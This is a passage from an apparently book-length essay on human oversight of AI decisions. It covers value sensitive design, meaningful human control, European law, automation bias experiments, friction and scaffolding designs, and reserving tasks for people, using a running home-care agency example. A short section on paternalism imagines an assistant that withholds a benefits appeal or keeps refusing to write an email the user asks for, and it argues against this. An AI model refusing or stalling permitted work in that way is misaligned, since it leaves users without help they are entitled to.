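Cociancig and Heuer reviewed 37 studies that applied value sensitive design to AI. Of these, 21 included all three kinds of investigation, but only one reported repeating any of them, although repetition is central to the method. Researchers seldom explained how they turned values into requirements, and often relied on their own judgment. Only one study mentioned generative AI, partly because the review covers work published up to 2024.

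Cociancig and Heuer propose a more explicit process. Researchers would first record their own values, then identify stakeholders with an established technique and state any ethical theory they were using. They would check their requirements by showing mock-ups to stakeholders or by comparing the design with an existing system, and then repeat the investigations. For a psychotherapy chatbot, this would mean interviewing users, holding focus groups with therapists, and comparing a prototype with a chatbot already in use.

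The chatbot study is only an outline, so it can't show that the process leads to better products. The check with mock-ups is the most promising step, because it comes at the point where the agency's client came to be treated like a parcel. If designers acted out a typical morning under the new planner, a client might well point out that nobody had consulted her.

### Designing for values that change

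A good set of requirements can also go out of date. *Value Change and Technological Design* (Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, 2023) gives several examples. Car designers used to concentrate on protecting the people inside, but have gradually given more weight to cyclists and pedestrians. Health became relevant to wind turbine design once studies linked turbine noise to problems among nearby residents. When the European Union outlawed battery cages for hens, designers had to translate animal welfare into new requirements for hen housing.

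Designers can try to anticipate such changes by writing scenarios, and can monitor values after launch. One tool, ValueMonitor, tracks values in written sources, though it would miss clients who write nothing. Since nobody can foresee every change, Van Der Weij and colleagues also recommend three design strategies:

- **Adaptability** means that people can change the system itself. The agency could raise the minimum visit or add a rule about carers' languages without buying new software.
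- **Flexibility in use** means that people can use the same system in different ways. A carer could follow the planner's suggested order or swap two visits after a client's bad night.
- **Value robustness** means that the design stays good enough if people come to rank or interpret their values differently. A rota that offers both familiar carers and fairly reliable arrival times would still serve clients if they began to care more about one than the other.

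Adaptability can also make a value easier to remove. A setting that lets the agency raise the minimum visit to 40 minutes also lets it cut the minimum to 15. The agency could allow managers to raise the minimum alone, but require the agreement of clients' and carers' representatives to lower it.

Van Der Weij and colleagues' advice on robustness also has a weakness. They suggest choosing the design that scores best on average across several possible sets of values, but a planner could score very well on average and still be terrible for clients who care most about privacy. It would be safer to reject any design that scores below an acceptable level on even one of these sets, then choose the design with the best average from the rest.

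## Keeping a person in charge of decisions

Designers can't write a requirement for every case, so they usually also include a "human in the loop", a person who approves or overrides what the machine proposes. For the home-care agency's eligibility score, a reviewer would open each applicant's file and either click "approve" or change the weekly hours.

Meaningful human control is more demanding. The phrase comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where critics pointed out that a soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on doesn't control much. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for it:

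- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
- **Tracing.** It is possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person who understands its abilities and effects, and who recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

The agency provides care mainly to help people who can't manage safely alone. For most applicants, the score reflects that need because it rises as their medical records get worse. It misses the need of an applicant who is terrified of the bath, because the form has no place to record her fear. Adding a reviewer doesn't help her if the reviewer sees only the same form.

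The agency also fails the tracing condition. The engineer who built the score understands it but has never expected to answer to the agency's clients. The director accepts responsibility in public but couldn't explain why one woman gets four hours and another gets ten. The reviewer's name is on every file, but she didn't choose the software and doesn't know how it works. The agency could meet the condition by appointing a head of assessment who knows what goes into the score, can suspend it and answers for its results.

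On this account, a person can be in control without approving each decision. For example, the head of assessment could adopt a rule that anyone leaving hospital with a broken hip immediately gets ten hours of care a week, and check every month how those clients are doing. Nobody would approve the individual awards, but the rule may satisfy both conditions better than the reviewer's clicks do.

A difficulty is that people in the same organisation have different reasons, and a score could closely track a finance manager's wish to cut hours. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count only *relevant moral* reasons, which excludes plain greed, but saving money to shorten the waiting list is a moral reason too. Someone still has to decide how much that reason should count against the applicant's needs.

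### What European law requires

The European right against fully automated decisions, which Adam-Prassl judged a failure, comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It covers decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for decisions based on health data, which the agency's score uses.

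European data protection authorities said in guidance adopted in 2018 that a decision still counts as "solely" automated if someone clicks "approve" only as a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice closed another gap in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender had refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it made no decision because it only supplied the score. The court held that producing a score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, applicants could be left without an explanation of their score, because the lender could not give one and the credit agency would not have to.

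The judgment could matter to the home-care agency if an outside firm calculates its scores. If reviewers almost always accept those scores, the law may treat the firm as the decision-maker. But the court did not say how much reliance counts as "strong", and a high approval rate alone can't prove strong reliance, because reviewers would also accept nearly every score if the scores were nearly always right.

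The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems by risk, instead puts duties on those who design them. Its high-risk category covers certain systems that control access to essential public and private services, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, so it would probably include the agency's score if the agency works for a public authority. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, as the Commission's *Article 14* page sets out. In the text reprinted by the law firm activemind.legal, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies and "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

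None of this binds the agency yet. Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

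*Automation bias in the AI Act* objects that the law concentrates on providers and does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. This is a good objection, because a provider can put a warning about automation bias on a reviewer's screen, but the reviewer's employer decides how many files she must finish each day. The Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't specify how much time they should have for each file.

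Two groups that advise the European Commission, one on science and one on ethics, issued a joint statement on 16 November 2026, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They argue that traditional guard rails are no longer enough. In their view, lower-risk uses of AI may advance faster, but uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse need stronger testing, human oversight and effective safeguards. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI independently of the companies that make it, and to learn from incidents and near misses. Their advice has no legal force. The emphasis on testing and learning from incidents is sensible, because a good deal of evidence suggests that human oversight is not enough on its own.

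### Why people stop checking

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers of automatic systems for settings such as chemical plants and aircraft install them because they do a job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that they are working. Even a highly motivated person can't keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Operators also get out of practice at taking over. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training operators.

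Experiments with doctors show that a wrong suggestion can mislead people who would normally know better. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Twelve of the 40 suggestions in the main set were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
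|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. No radiologists rated the same images without suggestions, so some of these mammograms may have been harder to rate.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), by Jabbour and colleagues, tested 457 clinicians with and without AI help as they diagnosed the causes of breathing failure in written cases. They were right 73% of the time alone, 76% with a good AI model, and 62% with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Showing clinicians which parts of the X-ray had influenced the biased model raised their accuracy only to 64%, although those parts were sometimes plainly irrelevant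 to the diagnosis.

Warning people about automation bias may not be enough either. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had received 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Doctors who saw correct AI advice on all six cases scored 85%, while those who saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the six scored 73%. The trial was small and had no group without AI, but the result is discouraging for a law that relies on overseers to "remain aware".

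All three studies used written cases or test images, and errors were much more common than they would be in a system fit for use. People might take more care with real patients. The radiation oncology team described earlier reported catching breaches of dose limits that its AI had missed, but its members were specialists who adjusted each plan themselves and could check it against numerical limits.

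In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies on how people should oversee algorithms used by governments. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some require that officials be free to override the machine, and some call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green found little evidence that people can do what these policies ask of them. The policies can also make a faulty system seem legitimate, because an agency can answer criticism by saying that a person makes the final decision.

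Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before adopting one. The public could then review the plan before the algorithm is adopted. This process is slower, and a small agency may lack the staff to test its oversight. But an agency that can't test whether its reviewers catch errors shouldn't tell applicants that the reviewers protect them.

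### Two hundred files a day

Suppose the home-care agency's reviewer has to check 200 files in eight hours. Without breaks, she has 2.4 minutes per file to do what an assessor used to do in an hour-long visit. If the software gets 2% of scores wrong, four of the day's files contain an error. With a better version that gets 0.2% wrong, she comes across one error every two and a half days on average.

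The better software is harder to check, even for a reviewer who never gets bored. Suppose every wrong file contains something odd, such as a low score for a man who uses a wheelchair, but 5% of the correct files look odd too. With the worse software, she sees about 14 odd files a day, and four of them are wrong. If she spends 20 minutes investigating each odd file, she finds an error every 70 minutes. With the better software, she sees about ten odd files a day, but only one in 26 is wrong, so finding an error takes her nearly nine hours. She would soon conclude, reasonably, that odd files are usually fine.

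Attention probably declines as well. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. The AI's errors may also change, since developers tend to fix the obvious ones and leave those that look plausible.

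The next table uses invented rates to show what happens when the reviewer handles 1,000 files in a week. It assumes that she catches half of the worse software's errors and a fifth of the better software's, and that she wrongly changes 1% of correct scores in both cases.

| In a week | Software wrong 2% of the time | Software wrong 0.2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scores before review | 20 | 2 |
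| Errors she corrects | 10 | 0.4 |
| Errors she misses | 10 | 1.6 |
| Correct scores she spoils | 9.8 | 10 |
| Wrong scores after review | 19.8 | 11.6 |

Applicants as a group are much better off with the more accurate software, because the reviewer misses only 1.6 of its errors a week instead of 10. But if the software makes an error about an applicant, the reviewer has a one-in-five chance of catching it, down from one in two.

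The bottom row is less favorable to the reviewer. With the worse software, she barely changes the total. With the better software, the agency ends up with nearly six times as many wrong scores as it would have had without her. To do more good than harm with the better software, she would have to turn fewer than about one in 2,500 correct scores into wrong ones. A reviewer who approves nearly everything might manage that, but she would catch very few errors.

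Real reviewers may do better or worse than this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), and their results give some reason to take the problem seriously. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when that was the person, and to fall short when it was the AI.

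### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The person protects the system and the company behind it from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) discusses Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the crew mishandled the plane. Many accounts blamed the pilots. But because of automation, they had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and they had to take over just when the speed sensors had failed.

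In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona with her bicycle. The back-up driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Accident investigators blamed her inattention, but also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation produces. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

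Vasquez did something wrong and was not only a victim of the technology. A fair test of blame is whether a careful person could have prevented the harm with the time, information and authority they had. Vasquez could probably have done so by watching the road, but the agency's reviewer usually couldn't. If a woman goes without help because of a bad score, the file will show that the reviewer approved it at 3.40 pm, but not that she had 2.4 minutes to do so. The agency should therefore record the time and information available to reviewers, and name the manager who set the workload.

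### Accuracy, accountability or dignity

People who call for human oversight may want any of three things, and an arrangement that provides one can easily fail to provide the others.

If the aim is accuracy, the agency should test whether people improve on the software's decisions and let them intervene only where they do. A second program that checks the form against the medical records for contradictions might catch more errors than a tired reviewer.

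Accountability requires someone who can explain the system, change it and put things right when it fails. That person needs authority over the software and the budget more than they need to see each file. The head of assessment could fill this role, but a reviewer who can only correct individual scores could not.

The third aim is to respect the applicant's dignity. If, as Susienka argues, she is owed the attention of a human being who treats her as a person, a reviewer she never hears from does almost nothing for her. She needs someone who will listen to her before refusing her, even if the decision stays the same. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) raises a similar question about whose agency the European advisers' statement should protect, the operator's, the overseer's or that of the person the decision affects. In its hypothetical example, a housing clerk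 has forty minutes to check 200 ranked applicants, who cannot tell the clerk anything in a form the ranking can take into account.

The three aims sometimes conflict. A conversation with the applicant may sway the assessor in favour of people who speak well, which makes the scores less accurate. An agency could limit this by having the assessor record new facts from the conversation, recalculate the score, and give a written reason for any further change. It should also tell applicants what its oversight is for, because "a person checks every decision" suggests that the oversight serves all three aims, when it may serve none of those that matter to them.

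### When oversight works

The reviewer needs enough time to form her own opinion and the authority to act on it. If approving the score takes one click, she should be able to overrule it without filling in a long form or explaining herself to a manager. She should also be able to suspend the software when she sees the same error several times.

A person reviewing an application that software has scored needs information the software didn't have. Otherwise, she can only repeat its analysis more slowly. Calling the applicant would help more than spending longer on the form. It also helps if she makes her own estimate before seeing the score, which is one of several ways to make users think before relying on the software.

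The reviewer also needs practice at assessing people and finding errors. Airport X-ray machines insert images of weapons into pictures of real luggage to test the staff and keep them alert. The agency could similarly plant a few wrong scores among her files each day and remove them before they reach anyone. It would then know how many of these she catches, which is the evidence Green asks for. Planting errors would also make them less rare, though it would train her to find only the kinds the agency has thought of.

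The agency can't provide all this for 200 files a day with one reviewer, so it has to choose which files she reads. Suppose the software proposes to refuse or reduce care in ten of the files. She could spend five hours on those, at half an hour each, including a call to the applicant. She could spend another two hours on ten files picked at random, at 12 minutes each. In the last hour, she could assess one applicant without seeing the score.

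Nobody would read the other 180 files. The random sample would show roughly how many errors they contain, but only slowly. At an error rate of 0.2%, she would expect to find one wrong file in the sample every ten weeks. The plan would also miss many new applicants who get some care but less than they need, since the software doesn't class them as refusals. They would have to ask for a review themselves, and a man with dementia may not know that he can. The agency could reach some of them by asking carers, who see what the form leaves out, to report any client whose hours seem too low.

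## Assistants designed to make people think

If the home-care agency's software hides its score until the reviewer has entered her own estimate, she has to think about the applicant before she can approve anything. A deliberate pause or extra step like this is called friction. Designers usually try to remove friction, since slow pages and cluttered screens waste effort. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this wasteful friction from friction that directs effort to the task itself, such as showing a user two conflicting analyses and letting her judge between them. The paper includes no experiment with users, but the distinction is useful because a reviewer who has to wait 30 seconds may think about the file or may just look at her phone.

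Cognitive forcing adds friction at the moment of decision and is meant to interrupt a quick judgment. Doctors used it before AI, for example by pausing to rule out a second diagnosis. It is supposed to preserve a person's own judgment, especially the ability to notice when the machine is wrong, so it has worked if a reviewer catches an error, even if she learns nothing from it. Scaffolding offers hints and partial steps, which are withdrawn as the learner improves. It is supposed to preserve the growth of skill, so it has worked only if the learner can later manage without it.

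### Deciding before the machine does

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied cognitive forcing, a technique from medicine, to AI advice. The study showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but it misidentified the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals. Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Of the three forcing designs, one had people choose before they saw the suggestion and then let them revise their choice, one made them wait 30 seconds to see it, and one showed it only if they clicked.

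When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, people using the ordinary designs followed it 64% of the time and chose correctly 8% of the time. With the forcing designs, people followed it 48% of the time and chose correctly 27% of the time. People with no AI chose correctly 49% of the time on the same meals, so the forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost with the ordinary designs.

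Across all the meals, people did about equally well with the forcing and ordinary designs, and better with either than with no AI. Since forcing helped when the AI was wrong, it probably also made people reject some good suggestions. That tradeoff would be worse with a more accurate AI, because there would be fewer errors to catch.

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. People found the forcing designs more complex than the other type, but their trust and their wish to use the system did not differ significantly between the two. The conclusion rests mainly on correlations showing that people who trusted and liked a system more did worse when it was wrong.

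The benefit also varied with how much people enjoyed mental effort, which Buçinca and colleagues measured as "need for cognition". When the AI was wrong, people with a high need for cognition got the whole answer right (both the ingredient to remove and the best replacement) 11% of the time with forcing, up from 2% without it. For people with a low need for cognition, the rise from 3% to 6% could have been chance. Both groups gained about equally on the simpler choice of what to remove. Forcing may therefore help least when people who dislike mental effort face hard problems.

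### A tutor that gives hints

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports the best-known test of AI scaffolding, a randomised trial with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. The trial took place during review sessions that made up about 15% of the maths curriculum in three grades.

Students first practised with their notes and textbook. One group also had GPT Base, a plain chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. A second group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was instructed to give hints without revealing the answer. Teachers contributed to those instructions. A third group had no AI. All the students then took an exam without any help.

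| Group | Practice grades, compared with no AI | Exam grades, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor giving hints | 127% higher | About the same |

An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that students with the plain chatbot often asked for solutions and copied them. They copied wrong ones too, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch*. Students with the tutor more often asked for help or tried an answer themselves. Students with the plain chatbot did not notice that they had learned less, so a school relying on student feedback would have missed the problem.

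The tutor largely removed the harm, but it did not clearly improve on a textbook. Students who used it did more than twice as well in practice, but Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* describes their exam scores as about the same as those of students without AI. It is also unclear how much of the protection came from the hints, since the teachers' input may have made the tutor more accurate and so exposed students to fewer mistakes.

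The trial compared two fixed designs, so it didn't test the gradual withdrawal of help that is part of scaffolding. *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues, 2026) describes a different sequence, discussed at a workshop of education researchers, in which the AI does little at first and takes on more as learners gain skill and confidence. The home-care agency could train assessors this way. In her first months, a new assessor would write each assessment herself and see the software's comments afterwards. Once she could reliably find the software's errors, it could start drafting for her.

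### Friction in office work

Chatbots now write whole documents and propose plans, so people have much more to check than a single suggestion. Three experiments from 2026 tested ways to keep people involved.

In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) had 297 American workers write two professional briefs with an AI model. Before the AI would draft anything for the first brief, about half of the workers had to fill in panels with the intended reader, the brief's purpose, and the arguments and objections it should cover. The others used an ordinary chat window, and nobody had the panels for the second brief.

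An AI judge scored the briefs from 1 to 4. Those written with the panels scored 0.09 points higher, and the same people's second briefs scored 0.07 points higher. Human raters saw a larger advantage in a sample of the briefs, but they read versions with the original headings and layout, which may have influenced them. Workers who had used the panels also gave the AI clearer instructions the second time. In a survey three days later, 65% of them could name the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the others, but only about half of the participants responded.

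The panels also slowed people down, with the first brief taking 28 minutes instead of 16. People who used them rated the AI as less helpful, felt less in control and reported a heavier mental load. Kewenig and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance, which is a reason for caution with effects this small. The skill that carried over was skill in directing an AI. Nobody wrote a brief without AI, so the experiment can't show whether the panels preserve the ability to write.

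The second experiment was about plans, the lists of steps an AI proposes before it starts work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-written plan and draft. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, and another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "proceed". The researchers measured over-reliance by checking whether people accepted a faulty plan in their written feedback.

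People who looked for assumptions over-relied least, and those who asked "what if?" over-relied most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the group that clicked "proceed". But in a further analysis that adjusted for the task and for differences between people, the assumptions step was associated with less accurate feedback than no step at all. Ghosh and colleagues recommend the assumptions step, but their results don't yet justify adding it to a product.

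The study's 12 interviews are more encouraging. Both kinds of question led people to read parts of the plan they had skipped and to go back to the source documents. Seven of the 12 people said the arrangement with no forcing step was the least useful, although one person complained that the "what if?" question "interrupted my thought process".

In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) added friction to every exchange with a chatbot. Their 24 participants each wrote eight short paragraphs: one alone, one with ordinary ChatGPT and six with the designs in the table. After each paragraph, participants rated how strongly they felt it was their own.

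| Arrangement | What the writer had to do | Average sense of ownership, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Write alone | 4.7 |
| Questions only | Answer the chatbot's questions, as it gave no answers | 4.3 |
| Long prompts | Write at least 20 words and get back about half as many | 3.9 |
| One sentence | Build the paragraph from one-sentence replies | 3.4 |
| Timer | Unlock the reply for 15 seconds at a time | 3.2 |
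| Answer first | Draft a reply before seeing the chatbot's | 3.0 |
| Four keys | Hold down four keys to see the reply | 3.0 |
| Ordinary ChatGPT | Nothing extra | 2.0 |

Chen and Gero also tested how well people remembered what they had written at the end of the session. On a scale from 0 to 1, recall averaged 0.88 when people had worked alone, 0.78 with the chatbot that only asked questions and 0.38 with ordinary ChatGPT. Five of the six designs improved recall over ChatGPT. The exception was drafting a reply first, perhaps because the chatbot then supplied polished prose that people could adopt without much thought.

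Each of the six designs took longer on average than writing without AI. Writing alone also gave the best recall and the strongest sense of ownership, so the simplest advice for a paragraph this short is to write it without AI. Friction makes more sense where the AI contributes something that people couldn't easily produce themselves.

These studies give designers a reason not to rely on user ratings. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *It Matters How You Say It*, found a similar mismatch when 98 people judged whether claims were true, with optional advice in one of eight styles. Step-by-step reasoning was among the styles that improved accuracy most, but people preferred a style that offered loosely related context. Each style was used with a different set of five claims, which may explain some of the difference. A straight answer also helped about as much as step-by-step reasoning,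 so making people work for an answer does not necessarily make them more accurate.

### Rules for the models

AI companies can also train a general assistant to consider whether its help is good for the user. In the version of its constitution published in January 2026, which sets out how Claude should think and behave, Anthropic wants Claude to avoid encouraging engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude should just supply it unless she has said she wants to improve her own skills. Anthropic also wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and to help them reason well by their own standards.

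OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, addresses reliance mainly in the context of relationships. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on respecting users' real-world ties, which discourages behaviour that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. The Spec handles learning largely through its rules about whose instructions come first. In one example, a developer sets up a maths tutor to give hints, and a student tells it to ignore that and solve the problem. The model should keep giving hints because the developer's instruction takes priority.

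Anthropic's standard suits individual users better, but Claude usually has to guess from a few lines of text what a user would endorse. A student who pastes in an exercise without comment looks much like a parent checking the answer. OpenAI's example needs no guesswork, but it protects learning only where a developer has thought to ask for it.

HumanAgencyBench, which Sturgeon and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests whether models support users' agency in practice. It uses AI models to write realistic user requests and to grade the replies on six kinds of behaviour:

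- asking clarifying questions
- avoiding attempts to manipulate the user's values
- correcting misinformation
- leaving important decisions to the user
- encouraging learning
- keeping appropriate social boundaries

Sturgeon and colleagues found that assistants gave low to moderate support for human agency, with large differences between developers. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation. More capable models were not consistently more supportive, so developers can't assume that making models more capable will solve the problem.

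Newer models have since replaced the ones scored here. The benchmark also measures only what models write, not its effect on the user, and this limit would apply to newer models too. The tutor in the Turkish school would probably have scored well for encouraging learning, yet its students did no better in the exam than those with a textbook. A fuller test would also measure what users can do alone some weeks later.

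### How friction fails

People find ways around friction. In Chen and Gero's study, one participant met the minimum prompt length by adding strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies. Workers in Kewenig and colleagues' study could earn a bonus for the best briefs. Even so, once the panels were removed, 37% of the workers who had used them pasted in the task's own wording, as did 44% of those who hadn't. People who can't get around a step can often open another chatbot on their phones. Users of OpenAI's Study Mode, which guides them through a problem step by step, can just switch it off.

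Friction may also become less effective as people get used to it. None of the experiments with adults tested a design for longer than a single session, so they don't show whether the effects last. Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains and found that their visual response to a computer security warning fell sharply after they had seen it once, though less so if its appearance kept changing. Similarly, an agency reviewer who must enter an estimate before seeing each score might soon type "ten hours" every time. The agency could vary the question, or ask it only on some files. Friction may also stay effective for longer if people enjoy it, as the oncology team seemed to enjoy its weekly bet on what the AI would plan.

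A 30-second wait on each of the reviewer's 200 files would also take an hour and 40 minutes of her day, time she needs for the proposed refusals.

Adding friction to an assistant wastes the user's time if no skill is at stake. A carer gains nothing from working out her own mileage before the software does. But writing one observation before she sees the software's draft note keeps up her habit of thinking back over the visit.

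**Someone has to decide which skills matter.** The earlier reasons for protecting a skill, such as needing it to check the machine's work, offer some guidance but don't settle who should apply them. Participants in the workshop that Viberg and colleagues describe asked whose values should prevail if AI is constrained to protect agency, and worried that rigid constraints could standardise education. An AI company is badly placed to choose for everyone, because it can't tell whether a particular user needs to be able to write a good letter or just needs one written. Employers know the job better, but may value only the skills that save them money. At the agency, carers and assessors should help choose, since they know which tasks teach them something about a client.

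### The charge of paternalism

Suppose a woman has until morning to appeal a cut to her benefits. At midnight she asks an assistant to write the appeal, and it asks her what she thinks her strongest argument is. The assistant could have written the letter but held back for her own good, which is paternalistic, and she has good reason to resent it. If she is tired, ill or writing in her second language, answering the question is also harder for her than for a confident writer. A design that requires holding down four keys would exclude some disabled people altogether.

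Some friction avoids the charge of paternalism because it protects someone other than the user. Making an agency's reviewer think before she approves a refusal protects the applicant, just as a surgeon's checklist protects the patient. The charge is also weaker in schools, which have more authority over what children practise than a company has over what adults practise. It is strongest when an adult wants help with her own affairs.

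One reply is to let people opt in to friction. Many of Chen and Gero's participants wanted something like this, such as an assistant that asked questions while they were forming ideas and gave direct help later. An opt-in respects people's choices, but it will probably attract those who already enjoy thinking hard. It also depends on people knowing they need it, and the Turkish students who copied answers didn't think they were learning less.

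Assistants could instead let users set goals in advance. A woman might say that she wants to get better at Spanish and never wants to learn about tax. The assistant would then correct her Spanish with hints and fill in her tax return without comment. This comes closest to Anthropic's standard, because she has told the assistant which reliance she endorses. But she may be late for work one day and want the Spanish email written for her. She set the rule, so she should be able to suspend it. If the assistant kept refusing, it would be putting what she wanted last month ahead of what she wants now, with no good way of knowing which she would stand by. It could write the email and ask later whether she still wants the hints.

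The third reply is that every assistant needs some default, and one that gives the full answer at once also shapes what people learn. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein have argued that designers may choose a default that helps people as long as it is easy to opt out. But defaults work largely because people don't bother to change them, which is awkward for a design meant to make people think. Most users also still get what the designer thinks is good for them.

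For most requests from adults, the best default is probably a direct answer with an offer to explain it. Hints are a better default in a product sold for learning, because its users have in effect asked for them. The hardest case is when someone asks an assistant to decide whether she should leave her partner. The assistant can reasonably ask what she wants, even if she didn't invite the question, because it can't give good advice without knowing. If she wanted help with a benefits appeal, the same question would only slow her down.

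## Reserving tasks for people

Reserving a task for people keeps the machine out of it altogether, whereas friction only tries to make people use the machine thoughtfully. The best-known defender of this strategy is Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions. He was alarmed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to treat patients with such programs. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers ought not to do certain tasks, even if they can.

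Weizenbaum objected to replacing people in any role that involves respect, understanding and love between persons, and he warned against uses of computers with irreversible side effects that nobody can fully foresee. Unlike the claim that a machine will never manage a task, his argument keeps its force once a machine manages it. In a hostile review, the computer scientist John McCarthy complained that moralising that is both vehement and vague invites authoritarian abuse. His warning is fair, and anyone who wants to forbid a use of machines should give a reason that other people can examine.

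### Three reasons to reserve a task

**Human involvement is part of what people value.** A client who wants her carer's company wants to be with a person, so a device that is better at conversation doesn't meet that need. The Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association applies similar reasoning to its Nebula Awards, which exclude any work written even partly by a language model. The rule has little effect on readers, who can still read machine-written novels.

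**The person affected has a claim to a human hearing.** If Susienka is right about recognition respect, the home-care agency owes an applicant a hearing with a person before it refuses her care. The applicant can waive the hearing, but the agency can't replace it with software to save money.

Human assessments, like home visits, are hard to bring back once the experienced staff have left. This would matter even if no applicant cared who assessed her. Letting each applicant decide doesn't solve the problem, because individually harmless choices of software together put the assessors out of work. But keeping a handful of assessors in practice may be enough to make human assessments possible to restore.

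### What might be left for people anyway

The economist Daniel Susskind has asked what paid work would remain if machines could do every economically useful task more productively than people. He identifies three limits on automation.

Susskind's "general equilibrium limits" come from comparative advantage. Suppose a machine can plan 60 rotas or wash two clients in an hour, while a carer can plan one rota or wash one client. The machine is better at both, but it gives up 30 rotas for each client it washes, while the carer gives up only one. So as long as machine time is scarce, it makes sense for the machine to plan and the carer to wash. Susskind stresses that this doesn't guarantee a living wage. If an hour of machine time cost £2, the machine could wash a client for £1, and the carer could charge no more than that for an hour's work.

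This limit is a prediction about markets, and it doesn't protect any value. If machines were relatively better at conversation than at lifting, carers would end up doing the lifting.

Preference limits exist where customers want a person to do the task. They may find beauty in the fact that a person painted a ceiling, or enjoy watching people compete. Chess has become more popular since computers overtook the best players. Customers may also want empathy. Susskind distinguishes understanding what someone feels, which machines can increasingly do, from feeling it too. But tastes can change, and a large enough improvement in quality or drop in price may outweigh them.

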